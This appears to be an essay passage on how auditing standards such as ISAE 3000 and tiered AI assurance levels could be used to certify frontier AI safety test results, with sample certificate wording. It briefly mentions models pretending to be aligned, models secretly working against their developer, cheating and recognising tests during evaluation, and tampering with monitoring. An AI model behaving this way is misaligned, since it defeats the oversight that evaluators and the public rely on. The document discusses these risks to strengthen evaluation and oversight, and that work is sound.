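*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the IAASB, the board that writes international auditing standards, is the international standard for assurance work outside ordinary financial audits. It describes two levels of confidence. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states the conclusion in a positive form, such as "the developer has stated the results correctly in all material respects". For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and states the conclusion in a negative form, such as "nothing came to our attention that makes us believe the results are materially wrong". A limited assurance report must also warn readers that the level of assurance is "substantially lower" than for reasonable assurance.

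In the invented case, a certifier who had read every log and the full list of runs could give reasonable assurance on the count. Limited assurance is probably the most anyone can offer on elicitation, because nobody can examine all the set-ups the testers didn't try.

A practitioner can also carry out "agreed-upon procedures", which the standard doesn't treat as assurance. The client and the practitioner agree on a list of steps, and the practitioner reports the findings from each step without drawing a conclusion. For example, the report might state that the practitioner opened ten logs and found two in which the model reached the server. This would suit a new field with few accepted methods. But the developer helps choose the steps and could leave out the search for missing runs.

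When something is wrong or missing, the practitioner has to modify the conclusion:

- A qualified conclusion accepts the claim "except for" a stated problem, such as a log that the practitioner couldn't read.
- An adverse conclusion rejects the claim. It would be right if the logs showed seven successes instead of two.
- In a disclaimer, the practitioner gives no conclusion, typically because the missing evidence might change the whole picture. A developer that withheld all its logs should get one.

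The practitioner can also withdraw from the work where the law allows it. But the standard does not permit an unqualified conclusion when missing evidence could make a material difference.

Several smaller rules in the standard would be useful for AI. If a claim has several parts, the practitioner can give a separate conclusion on each, with a different level of assurance. The company must state in writing that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of. A practitioner who relies on an outside expert remains fully responsible for the conclusion. A practitioner who later learns a fact that might have changed the report must respond to it but doesn't have to keep checking, which looks too weak for a product that may change soon after the report is issued.

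AI evaluators can't simply put the standard's name on their work. Practitioners who aren't accountants have to follow ethics and quality-control rules at least as demanding as those for accountants, and AI evaluation has no such profession-wide rules yet. But evaluators already use some wording similar to the standard's. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". This is not quite an adverse conclusion, because a badly supported claim can still be true. METR also criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on, and noted that its review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not the stronger Claude Mythos Preview.

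Evaluators can sometimes say more about how risk has changed than about its absolute level. In November 2025, METR judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk step up from earlier models, after estimating its time horizon at 75 to 350 minutes. Such a comparison is reliable only if the earlier judgement was sound and the developer disclosed any important change in how it trained the model.

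### Four levels of assurance

"Reasonable" and "limited" describe how sure a certifier is, but not what access to an AI developer it would need. Brundage and colleagues address access with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, auditors rely mostly on what the company tells them about one system. At the higher levels, they examine the whole company and allow for the possibility that it is lying. The third column below applies each level to the invented filing.

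| Level | Typical access | What a certifier could claim | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months of testing through an interface, with safety filters on and off; some company documents | "In our own tests, we found no sign that the model reliably completes attacks like this" | The model needs better elicitation; the company hid something |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; samples of test logs, some model internals, decision records, interviews across the company | "We repeated a sample of the company's runs with similar results, and it followed its release procedure" | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
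| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | "The company ran no other tests of this kind and has no undisclosed large training runs" | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | "This holds even if the company tried to deceive us" | Completely new methods of evasion |

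An AAL-1 auditor would probably never hear of the eleventh run. AAL-2 auditors look for this sort of selective reporting and might find the run if it fell within their sample. Auditors at either level are unlikely to uncover a determined fraud.

Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. Several contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have some interest in the demand for them. Still, Brundage and colleagues openly acknowledge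 that AAL-1, the cheapest level, establishes little.

They also explain how an auditor can assess a model correctly but misjudge the company. The auditor may examine the safest product but not a riskier internal model. Parts that are safe alone may be dangerous together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat is given tools and many hours to work. Or a company may protect its public service well but its stored models badly, so a thief could run a stolen copy without safeguards. A certificate for the hypothetical network test would cover none of these risks.

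### What the labs allow today

Most outside testing before release is still close to AAL-1. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, a version without guardrails and the model's unedited reasoning, and answered a questionnaire. OpenAI also had to approve the report. METR said it changed no conclusions as a result, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

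In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went somewhat further by letting METR test their most capable internal models, including ones the public couldn't use, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Every published certificate should include a similar statement, because readers can't otherwise tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or the certifier's main objection.

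The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI have much of the access that AAL-2 requires. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo will see OpenAI's training checkpoints (saved versions of a model in progress), relevant training data, and records of behaviour that the company's monitors flagged. Apollo will use this evidence to assess four claims about whether models secretly work against their developer, including that training didn't reward such behaviour and that the models haven't tried it during internal use. Its reports will also list the questions it couldn't assess. This evidence might support fairly strong statements on those four claims, but it wouldn't support one about the network test.

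Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic wants evaluators to be able to notice when a test has failed, for instance because a model is only pretending to be aligned. METR's six people at Anthropic can look for such failures across a wide range of internal material, but they can't read all of it. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to make real findings where it has time to look and to miss things elsewhere. That is a good reason for a certificate to list what the team examined, and a weaker reason not to have the team.

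No developer has publicly offered AAL-3, which would require giving outsiders authority to examine any system or decision. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see and which risks they investigate. So for now, an outside certifier can truthfully say only that it found no hidden test results in the places it looked, not that the developer has none.

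### Wording for the five statements

The invented filing combines five claims in one sentence. A truthful version would separate them and give each its own evidence and level of confidence. In the wordings below, "we" means whoever certifies the statement.

**The runs gave this result.** This is the easiest statement to certify, and it can be positive.

> On 4 and 5 May, the developer started 11 runs of the network test on the version of the model named above. One run crashed after 20 minutes, before the model reached the protected server. The model reached the server in 2 of the other 10 runs. We read the logs of all 11 and found no record of any other runs.

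The certifier needs the complete logs, the definition of success that the testers wrote before the evaluation, and something that identifies the exact model. To check for missing runs, the certifier also needs a record that the evaluation team doesn't control, such as the bill for computing power.

**The test was sound and the elicitation adequate.** Here the certifier should describe the set-up and offer only limited assurance.

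> The testers switched off the model's safeguards and gave it the tools and budget listed in the annex. We tried a budget ten times larger and two other sets of tools. Nothing we found suggests that a skilled attacker with similar resources would succeed much more often. We did not test the model with a human helper.

The evidence includes results at several budgets, a search of the transcripts for refusals, cheating and signs that the model recognised the test, and a check that a competent person can complete the task. If the success rate was still rising at the largest budget, the certifier has to replace the third sentence with a statement that the score reflects this set-up and probably understates what the model can do.

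**The model does not cross the threshold.** With 2 successes in 10 runs, the certifier can't confirm this and should say so.

> The observed success rate was 20%, with an exact 95% interval of 3% to 56%. This result does not establish that the model's success rate is below the 50% threshold.

With 8 in 40, the certifier could write:

> With the tools and budget described above, the model's success rate on this test is below the 50% threshold. The observed rate was 20%, with an exact 95% interval of 9% to 36%.

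Besides the count, the certifier needs the text of the threshold and proof that the developer chose the number of runs and the statistical method in advance. When the threshold depends on a phrase like "reasonably hardened targets", an interval can't show whether it was met. The certifier would also need the company's written reasons and the views of hacking experts, including any who disagreed, and could then say whether the company's conclusion was a reasonable reading of the evidence.

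**The company followed its framework.** A certifier can often give a positive conclusion here, with exceptions.

> The developer carried out the tests and reviews that its framework of 1 February required before this release, except that it did not repeat the network test after giving the model a web browser. We examined the records of this release only.

The certifier needs the version of the framework in force at the time, dated review and approval records, and interviews to find out whether people did what the records describe. The certifier must also compare the released model and its settings with those tested. If a test central to the release decision is missing, an "except for" qualification is too mild, and the conclusion should be adverse.

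**The remaining risk is acceptable.** No evaluation can establish this, so the certifier should confirm the decision and disclaim the judgement.

> The company's leaders decided on 20 May that the remaining risk was acceptable, for the reasons in section 6. They had the results above, including the uncertainty about the threshold, when they decided. We give no conclusion on whether the risk is acceptable.

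The evidence is the signed decision, the papers the leaders received and when they received them. If a law defined acceptable risk, a certifier could also check whether the leaders had applied that definition. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would define it by weighing the risk against a model's benefits. Whether the leaders struck the right balance would still be a matter of judgement.
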